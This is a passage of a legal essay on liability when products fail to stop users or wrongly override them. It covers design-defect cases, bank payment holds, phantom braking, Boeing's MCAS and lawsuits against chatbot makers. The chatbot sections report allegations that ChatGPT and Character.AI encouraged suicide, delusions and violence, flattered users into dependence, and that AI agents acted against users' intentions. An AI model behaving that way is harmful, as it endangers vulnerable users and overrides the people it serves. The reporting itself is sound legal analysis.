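Mill would have held back the man at the damaged bridge only until he knew about the damage. Whether that principle supports Singapore's law depends on what counts as knowing. By the time the police issue an order, the victim has usually heard the scam warning but does not believe it. The order therefore goes beyond soft paternalism if hearing the warning is enough. If the victim must also understand the danger, the order is still soft paternalism, but the authorities can keep overruling anyone who persistently disagrees with them. Somewhat reassuringly, the police, unlike a bank, do not have to refund the victim if they do nothing, so they have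 less financial reason to intervene too often.

### American banks have less to lose

In the United States, banks generally need not refund payments that the customer authorised. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects customers against transfers that someone else makes without their authority, so a customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. This protection does not cover transfers that customers make themselves, even if a fraudster tricked them into it.

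The distinction can produce strange results. A bank must normally refund a customer if a fraudster tricks them into revealing a passcode and uses it to send $2,000, but it normally owes nothing if the fraudster tricks the same customer into pressing "send". The customer is equally gullible in both cases, but the law treats only the first transfer as someone else's act.

There are exceptions. Since 2023 Zelle, a payment network owned by several large American banks, has required its members to refund some victims of fraudsters who pose as a bank, a business or a government agency. Brokers have a separate power to hold suspicious withdrawals by older clients. But where no such rule applies, a bank's main financial reason to hold a payment is to keep its customers' goodwill.

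American banks are also freer than British ones to refuse wire transfers, the usual way to send large sums. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank need not accept a customer's wire order unless it has agreed to. A British bank needs a contractual or legal ground to refuse a suspicious transfer, but if it sends the money and the customer turns out to have been defrauded, it may have to pay half of the customer's refund.

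## Liability for failing to stop the user

British banks refund scam victims because a regulator ordered them to. Most makers of machines and software have no such order, so people injured through their own mistakes usually have to persuade a court that a better product would have protected them. American law treats this as a claim of design defect, which concerns how the maker designed the product rather than how it built or labelled it.

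### How courts judge a design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well when anyone can see that something went wrong, as when a parked car rolls away with its brake on, but it works badly for a missing safeguard that most people have never heard of, because they don't know how safe the product could have been.

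Under the risk-utility test, liability instead depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's risks at acceptable cost. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, adopts this test and requires the plaintiff to prove that such a design existed. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the plaintiff need not build a prototype and can instead have an expert testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted the design when it sold the product. However, the alternative must be safer overall, not just in the plaintiff's accident. This condition matters for interlocks and automatic brakes, which prevent some accidents and can cause others.

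California lets a plaintiff win under either approach. The state supreme court set this rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978). Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader, a machine he had little experience with, to raise lumber on steeply sloping ground. Coworkers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar, seat belts and an automatic lock on the lever that levelled the load. The maker's experts replied that he had used it on the wrong terrain, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape in an emergency.

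The jury found for the maker, but the court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to consider only whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use". A maker must also allow for uses it did not intend but could reasonably foresee. The court held that a design is defective if it does not meet ordinary consumers' expectations in such use. Even a design that meets those expectations is defective if it caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on makers because they know most about the feasibility and cost of alternatives.

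In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Even in California, courts therefore usually decide claims about complicated safeguards by weighing a design's risks against its benefits.

### Mistakes, obvious dangers and missing guards

The choice of test affects three common arguments against a person who says the product should have stopped them.

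| The maker's argument | Consumer expectations alone | Restatement (Third), section 2(b) | California after *Barker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | Fails if ordinary users would expect the product to cope with it | Fails if the mistake was foreseeable and a reasonable design would have reduced the harm | Fails if the mistake was foreseeable and the design fails either test |
| The danger was obvious | Often succeeds, because people expected the danger | Counts in the maker's favour but does not decide the case | Does not bar the claim |
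| Someone removed the guard | Often succeeds, because people expect an unguarded machine to be dangerous | May fail if the removal was foreseeable and a reasonable design would have allowed for it | May fail if the removal was foreseeable |

In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), which concerned a power mower with an unguarded hole, the Supreme Court of California held that the injured person did not have to prove he was unaware of the defect. If an obvious danger always defeated the claim, a maker could protect itself by leaving a hazard in plain sight. Obviousness can still reduce the damages, because someone who ignores a plain danger may be partly at fault.

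States differ more over missing guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court cleared the maker of a moulding machine after an employer cut a hole in its safety gate, although the maker knew the employer did this. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn people not to use it without its guard. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* observes that leaving out a warning can often look negligent because warnings are so cheap, but that too many of them desensitise users.

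### A table saw without a flesh-sensing brake

Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor in April 2005 when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi table saw. His employer had bought the saw at Home Depot for $179. Osorio argued that the saw should have had SawStop, a device that senses contact with flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. SawStop's inventor, Stephen Gass, had shown it to Ryobi in 2000, but none of the major toolmakers had adopted it. Osorio alleged that they feared that if one of them adopted it, the others' saws would look defective and expose them to liability.

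The jury awarded $1.5 million and found Osorio 35% at fault. That finding would have reduced a negligence award to $975,000, but he received the full amount because the jury also found a breach of warranty, and the reduction did not apply to that claim.

In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*, a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Torruella (2011). Massachusetts juries weigh how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it costs, and what drawbacks it has. Ryobi argued that Osorio had to prove his alternative design satisfactory on each point. The court disagreed, holding that the jury could weigh the points together.

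Gass testified that SawStop would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. That could nearly double the price of Osorio's saw, but it is small compared with the cost of the injury. If each prevented injury would otherwise cost $1.5 million, putting a $150 device on every saw would pay for itself by preventing one injury per 10,000 saws.

This sum leaves out false alarms. Gass conceded that the brake can trigger when nobody is touching the blade, especially in wet or pressure-treated wood, and contractors' saws get rained on. Each activation uses up a brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade. The jury heard this evidence and could have decided that it made the alternative impractical. The appeals court did not hold that every saw without the device is defective, so another jury might have decided that way.

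Ryobi also argued that Osorio was really attacking all cheap, portable saws. Courts generally refuse to condemn a whole category of product. An earlier court had held, for example, that a Volkswagen microbus did not have to protect its occupants as well as an ordinary car, since buyers could see what they were giving up for the extra space. Torruella replied that Osorio had proposed a specific alternative, and that both sides had debated it in hours of testimony.

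Osorio had not been using the saw's blade guard, and the fence that guides the wood was off. Ryobi blamed him for this, but he argued that users commonly remove this equipment and that Ryobi should have designed for it. A flesh-sensing brake addresses the problem of removed guards well because, unlike the 1974 seat-belt interlock, it doesn't interfere with the user until the moment of danger.

### A bus alarm the buyer did not want

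In September 1988 a reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver for Huntington Coach, in the company's parking yard. Huntington had declined the manufacturer's offer of an alarm that sounds automatically whenever the bus goes into reverse.

Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, explained why in testimony described in the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). The yard was in a residential neighbourhood where people already complained about noise, parking the buses required a lot of reversing, and he said the alarm "screams". Clifford told the drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn instead. Most of the alarms would have been false, with nobody behind the bus.

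The court refused to let the claim about the missing alarm go to a jury. It held that a maker does not have to include an optional safeguard as standard equipment if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the safeguard is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own intended use. In those circumstances the buyer can decide better than the maker, who does not know whether the bus will park beside houses or in an empty field.

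Clifford was not the person likely to be run over, which weakens this reasoning. Scarangella had no say in the purchase, and she testified that she heard no horn. New York's highest court returned to the problem in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), with an opinion by DiFiore. Elias Fasolas had rented a small loader for two days. A tree entered its open cab and crushed him. The rental company had not bought an optional door, which cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million after the trial judge told it to consider whether the loader was safe enough for the rental market.

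The court ordered a new trial on the manufacturer's liability. It reasoned that the exception for knowledgeable buyers could apply to a rental company, which may know its customers and control who gets which machine. It also said that the person who declines a safeguard does not have to be the one at risk. This rule makes sense for a business that screens its customers carefully, but it also lets a buyer save money by declining a safeguard that would protect someone else.

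The buyer must at least have known about the choice. In 2021 New York courts doubted that the exception applied where an employer testified that he "didn't know" a reversing alarm was available for his truck. A software maker that relied on the exception would have trouble if its safeguard was a setting that few customers found.

### A missing airbag and the politics of safety

Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belts when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree in 1992. She sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. The US Supreme Court barred the claim by five votes to four, for reasons given in FindLaw's text of *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

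Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called pre-emption. Under the federal car safety statute, complying with a safety standard "does not exempt" a maker from liability under common law, the judge-made law on which such suits rest. Justice Breyer concluded that this clause preserved suits that would hold makers to more than a federal minimum, but not suits that would defeat a federal standard's purpose.

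The standard that applied to Geier's car was more than a minimum. It required only 10% of each maker's 1987 cars to have airbags or other passive restraints, and it deliberately let makers choose among several kinds. The Department of Transportation wanted time to improve airbags, which were expensive and could injure children, and to win over the public. It feared a backlash like the one against the seat-belt interlock. A court ruling that every Accord needed an airbag would have undone the choice and the gradual introduction.

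The backlash of 1974 thus helped defeat, 26 years later, a lawsuit by someone who had buckled up. Justice Stevens, dissenting, wrote that letting state courts decide whether a 1987 car needed an airbag would not have frustrated the government's aims "one whit". He had a point about incentives, since Honda could have kept selling cars without airbags and paid damages. But Breyer took better account of how public hostility can defeat a safeguard.

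Even after *Geier*, a maker can sometimes be sued over a choice that a regulation allowed. National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases* describes the Court's later ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a minivan whose rear aisle seat had only a lap belt. The federal standard at issue in *Geier* also allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat, but the Court let the family's suit proceed because keeping that choice open was not an important aim of the regulation.

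### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and makes their makers liable without proof of negligence. Its preamble mentions AI systems by name. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

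A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This version of the consumer expectations test depends on what the public may legitimately demand rather than what buyers believe. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble says that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, which would easily cover Osorio's hand slipping. Its examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children.

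Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Such a failure by an alarm or interlock is therefore itself evidence of a defect.

Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product is defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules could help a family that has a dead relative's chat history but not the company's records of what its software detected.

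Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a user whose AI agent sends their savings to a thief will have to rely on some other law.

A chatbot's bad advice may also fall outside the directive, whose preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in *VI v Krone* (2021), holding that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A chatbot's maker could argue that the same reasoning applies to the chatbot's advice. The counterargument is that an AI system generated the advice, and the directive covers AI systems.

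Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts face the same difficulty with words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. Chatbots resemble both books and charts, since they convey ideas and people also use them as tools.

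The leading ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Her objections included the app's imitation of human relationships and its lack of effective age checks.

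In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A failure to check users' ages, for example, is part of the app's design whatever its characters say. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output as speech, and that users had a right to receive it. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

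The distinction between design and ideas is sensible but hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly design. A character that encourages a lonely teenager to stay in the conversation is harder to classify, because the company designed it to be engaging but the harm comes through words. The ruling is also well known but has limited authority. It decided only whether the case could proceed and does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal or a trial could test it.

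### What the Raine family wants ChatGPT to do

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended the conversation or alerted anyone.

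If that is right, the detector worked and the product did too little with the result. This helps the parents under a risk-utility test, because a maker that has already built a detector can hardly argue that detection was infeasible. The maker could still argue that the stronger response would have harmed other users.

The parents asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, and alerts to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also wanted ChatGPT, which had mostly used soft stops, to use hard ones by automatically ending any conversation about self-harm and refusing questions about methods in a way users could not get around.

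OpenAI answered that Adam had misused the product. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Under *Barker*, a user's breach of the terms does not defeat a claim if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The repeated referrals help OpenAI more on causation, since a jury might doubt that one more intervention would have changed the outcome.

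Ending conversations automatically could also cut off many users by mistake. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would flag 135 of the 150 who showed such signs and about 1,000 others. Roughly 88% of its alarms would be false.

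Showing a helpline number to those 1,000 people barely inconveniences them, and the benefit could easily justify it. Contacting their parents is a bigger intrusion, and in some families a dangerous one. Ending the conversation could hurt even a person whom the detector has correctly identified, by cutting them off at a bad moment. Settling whether it helps more than it harms would require comparing outcomes for people in crisis, which the figures on flagged messages don't measure. Setting a stricter threshold for the stronger responses, and having a trained person review the case first, would avoid many of the false alarms. OpenAI adopted a version of this in September 2025, when it introduced parental controls that can alert parents after human review.

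### Other claims and defences

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the private cases against OpenAI in California now proceed together before one court. Some concern harms other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication. They say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This claim is closer to the mushroom book case than Garcia's is, because the alleged harm lies in the content of the advice. Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for one patient.

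Claims by people whom a user has attacked raise a different problem. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The strength of that defence depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT, since many people ask about guns or past shootings and very few are planning an attack.

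Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the blame.

### The states' suits

State governments have begun to sue as well. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the first state action over an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) says the state wants civil penalties and an order that would, among other changes, stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

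On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share lawyers and much of their text. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that it flattered users and imitated human emotion to make them dependent on it.

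These are mostly consumer protection claims, which gives the states an advantage over the families. A state that alleges deception has to show that the company misled people about safety. It does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product or that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, without making the chatbot any safer.

The plaintiffs also complain about AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI is therefore accused of making software that disregards its users as well as software that goes along with them too readily.

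OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. In a deception case, such improvements support the company's claim to take safety seriously, but a state may ask why it described the earlier version as safe.

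### Laws on signs of suicide

New York and California have passed laws without waiting for the courts. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. The companion must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

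California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

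Both laws require a referral but let the user carry on talking. This is much milder than the automatic ending the Raines asked for, and it is a reasonable minimum given how many alarms are likely to be false. The reports California receives will show how often chatbots intervene, but not how often they do so wrongly or fail to intervene when they should. Following the protocol also does not protect a company from a claim of defective design, because SB 243 leaves the company's other legal duties in place.

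## Redress for users who are wrongly overruled

Osorio and the Raine family sued because a product failed to intervene. Users also complain about products that intervene when they shouldn't, as when a car brakes for no reason or a bank blocks a genuine payment. If the intervention injures someone, ordinary product liability law applies and the damages can be very large. A user who loses only time, money or an opportunity usually recovers little or nothing.

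### Phantom braking

Product liability law is of little use when phantom braking does no damage, because in most American states it does not cover purely financial loss. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines, that when a product harms only itself, buyers have not received what they paid for, which is a matter for contract law. Most phantom-braking suits therefore claim that owners paid too much for their cars because the maker broke its warranty or hid the fault. Few people would sue alone over that amount, so lawyers bring these claims as class actions, which require the owners' cases to have enough in common.

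Nissan owners failed on that point. They reported sudden braking at low overpasses, in parking garages and at railway crossings, and a trial judge let them proceed as ten class actions under the laws of ten states. In November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed that decision for all ten classes. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton noted that some drivers of the 14 models may never have experienced sudden braking or sought a repair. Nissan had also issued two updates to the system, and the share of cars that received them varied, according to Midpage (2024), a legal database. Because the system was no longer the same in every car, the owners could not simply claim that it did not work.

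The plaintiffs also faced the problem of reliance, which means showing that the maker's statements or silence influenced each purchase. Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit* (2024), a law firm analysis, points out that this can defeat a class action even under consumer laws that do not mention reliance. The court did not decide whether the brakes were defective, but under its reasoning, a software update that helps some users of a product can make it harder for all of them to sue together.

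A lawsuit by Honda owners over automatic braking reached a jury. According to *Honda Accord and CR-V Automatic Braking Lawsuit*, a page by the owners' lawyers, Gibbs Mura, some drivers said their cars braked hard at highway speed with nothing ahead, and some said they had heard that no fix existed. The case began eight years before the trial and originally covered several driver-assistance features. It was later narrowed to automatic braking in 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords in certain states, but still covered more than 100,000 drivers. According to Varona (2026), in *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*, Honda's lawyer told the jury that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by the industry's standards.

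Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 the jury rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law. Honda's argument is reasonable up to a point, since every automatic brake will sometimes activate wrongly. But it is hard to say how often is too often, because the US standard tests for false activations in only two staged situations.

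Regulators can order a repair without owners having to sue. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking, and it sent a corrected version over the internet within days. For most owners that is better than a small cheque from a lawsuit several years later. But NHTSA's much larger investigation of Tesla, opened in February 2022, had led to no recall by early 2025. In April 2024 the agency widened its Honda investigation to nearly three million cars. Australian Tesla owners began a class action in February 2025 over unexpected braking, battery range and self-driving claims.

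Anyone hurt in a crash caused by phantom braking can bring an ordinary claim for defective design, but the carmaker may not be the one who pays. In the most likely crash, the car behind hits the one that braked, and American courts often presume that the rear driver was following too closely. The injured person can then recover from that driver's insurer without having to prove anything about the software.

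### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

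Each MCAS activation lasted up to about ten seconds. Pilots could counter it with the switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high nose. Flipping two cutout switches stopped it for good, but pilots first had to work out what was moving the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Pulling back hard on the control column did not interrupt MCAS, although it had interrupted automatic nose-down movements on earlier 737s.

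On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, when an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. That crew used the cutout switches and landed safely.

Boeing then reminded airlines of the procedure, but on 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots used the cutout switches, but the plane was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

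Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. The company also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

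The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for a false activation in a simulator. The limit of one activation is perhaps the most important change, because continuing to pull the nose up is strong evidence that the pilots mean to do so, and the original software did not use that evidence.

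Bereaved families sued, and Boeing settled most of the cases. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages in return. The first of these cases to reach a verdict ended in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to mislead the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not cover the system's design. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in 2025 the two sides made another, worth $1.1 billion. Judge Reed O'Connor criticised the new deal but dismissed the charge in November 2025, and some of the victims' families appealed. The only individual to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in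 2022.

People who had lost only money did much worse, unless they were large customers. The 2021 agreement set aside $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Passengers who had flown safely also sued, arguing that they had overpaid for tickets on a plane with a hidden defect. In *Earl v. Boeing* (2022) a federal appeals court ruled that they had suffered no injury. It reasoned that if the public had known about the defect, the airlines would have had fewer planes and fares would have gone up. The Southwest pilots' union has done better so far. It sued Boeing over pay that members lost during the grounding, and the Texas Supreme Court let the suit continue in June 2025.

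### Genuine payments that banks blocked

A British bank that wrongfully refuses a payment can face substantial damages. In *Kpohraror v Woolwich Building Society* (1996), staff refused a £4,550 cheque because they mistakenly thought someone had reported it lost. Woolwich corrected the error within about a day, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £5,550 for the damage to the customer's creditworthiness. The court rejected his claim for lost trading profits because Woolwich could not have foreseen that one day's delay would make him lose a deal.

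Customers whose genuine payments fail a fraud check can rarely claim for breach of contract, because banks' terms now let them delay or refuse payments they reasonably suspect are fraudulent. Customers can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts that decides what is fair and reasonable. It can award money for distress, which English courts seldom do for a breach of contract.

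The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5568686* concerns Mr K, a Halifax customer who tried to pay for an investment in November 2024. He had known the owner of the business for years and had often visited it. He had confirmed the account details by calling a number he already had, and the bank's name check matched. Halifax still kept him in a branch for two and a half hours, where staff showed him videos about scams, and he spent another two hours on the phone to its fraud team. He spent six hours in total on the payment, which Halifax never made. He then used an account with another firm, which sent the money in three minutes.

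Halifax also blocked Mr K's online banking, and paid him £125 because that block was wrong. The ombudsman found it fair to block the payment, because there were "a number of red flags", and so awarded nothing for the six hours. The published decision does not list the red flags, so a reader cannot judge whether they outweighed what Mr K had shown the branch. The other firm's three-minute payment is weaker evidence than he thought, since that firm may have been careless. But once a customer has answered every question, each further hour of checking is less likely to uncover a scam, and the decision sets no point at which Halifax should have stopped.

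Other customers have fared similarly.

| Blocked payment | Delay and losses claimed | Award for the block | Award for other failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, Halifax | One day; six hours' effort and embarrassment | None | £125 for blocking online banking |
| £10,000 to customer's own new account, Barclays | Three days; a lost bonus and better interest | None | None |
| Repayment of a friend's loan, NatWest | One day; lost earnings and over £100 in calls | None | £200 for a confusing and unsympathetic call |
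| About £14,000 to customer's own account, NatWest | Part of a day; distress and harm to reputation | None | £250 for poor phone service |
| NZ$500,000 for gold, a New Zealand bank | A higher price for the gold | None | NZ$1,500 for poor communication |

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5811417*, Barclays cancelled a customer's payment and blocked his account after he did not answer its calls, which he said never reached his phones. The block lasted until he contacted the bank three days later. The ombudsman accepted that he was a genuine customer who had suffered a loss, but dismissed his complaint because Barclays had followed its own procedure, and added that the ombudsman service should not interfere with a bank's internal processes. This is a weak form of review, because a bank can follow its procedure perfectly even if the procedure is overcautious.

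In the two NatWest cases, the Financial Ombudsman Service held that the bank had been entitled to stop the customers' payments, but both customers received compensation for poor service. In *DRN-5885237*, the bank told a man who was abroad that he had to visit a branch, then sent him a link to complete the checks online. In *DRN-5849948*, it failed to call a visually impaired woman back and put her through to an automated line that asked for her 16-digit card number.

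The woman also argued that, under the *Philipp* ruling, NatWest had no right to question a payment she had authorised. The ombudsman agreed that the bank had no Quincecare duty to intervene, but held that its terms gave it the right to, so *Philipp* is little help to customers whose bank stops a genuine payment.

In the New Zealand case, reported in Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, the customer said his gold became more expensive during the delay because the exchange rate changed. Nicola Sladden, the ombudsman, called such frustration "a small price to pay" for avoiding a scam. That is true for a customer who was about to be scammed, but this customer was not, so he got no benefit from the delay.

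Banks may settle the clearest complaints before an ombudsman rules, so these few decisions are not a representative sample. The British service charges firms several hundred pounds for most cases, even those the firm wins. A persistent customer can therefore cost a bank far more than £125, although few people will pursue a complaint for months over a one-day delay.

### What regulation 94A covers

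A British bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, but regulation 94A of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires it to pay any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. The customer does not have to show that the bank was at fault, and the bank must pay whether or not it eventually sends the money.

The duty does not cover lost opportunities. The Financial Conduct Authority made this explicit after firms complained that its draft guidance did not reflect the narrow liability the Treasury intended. Suppose a bank holds two genuine payments for three days. One would have paid a credit card bill, and the customer incurs a £12 late fee. The other would have bought £20,000 of shares, which rise by 5% in the meantime. The bank owes the first customer £12 but owes the second nothing for the missed £1,000 gain.

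There are sensible reasons for this limit. The shares could have fallen instead, and a customer whom the delay saved from a loss would not share the saving with the bank. A bank that had to cover every missed bargain might also stop holding payments that were scams. The argument that the bank cannot foresee the loss defeated the claim for trading profits in 1996, but it is weaker today because a fraud check usually includes asking what the payment is for. By the end of the call, the bank often knows what a delay would cost.

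The Financial Conduct Authority also expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually sent it. Some respondents to its consultation wanted figures on how many delays were justified. The regulator decided to gather data informally from firms first and consult on a permanent scheme later. Figures on justified delays would help supply the count of needless holds that Frontier Economics lacked.

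### American brokers and the safe harbour

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, lets firms hold a customer's withdrawal or trade if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer financially. Its rule, *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

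The first hold can last 15 business days. The firm must start an internal review immediately, and within two business days it must tell the customer's "trusted contact" and everyone authorised to use the account, except anyone it suspects. If the review supports its belief, the firm can extend the hold by 10 business days, and then by another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The hold can therefore last 55 business days, or 11 weeks, and an authority can extend it further.

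The rule is a safe harbour that protects firms that follow it from punishment under FINRA's rules on commercial honour, misuse of customers' funds and account transfers, which a broker might otherwise breach by withholding a client's money. It does not require a firm to place a hold, and it does not stop the customer from suing. When FINRA proposed the rule, JD Supra's *Is It Safe?* explained that the safe harbour offers "regulatory relief" and not immunity from civil claims. Many states have separate laws that do give firms some immunity.

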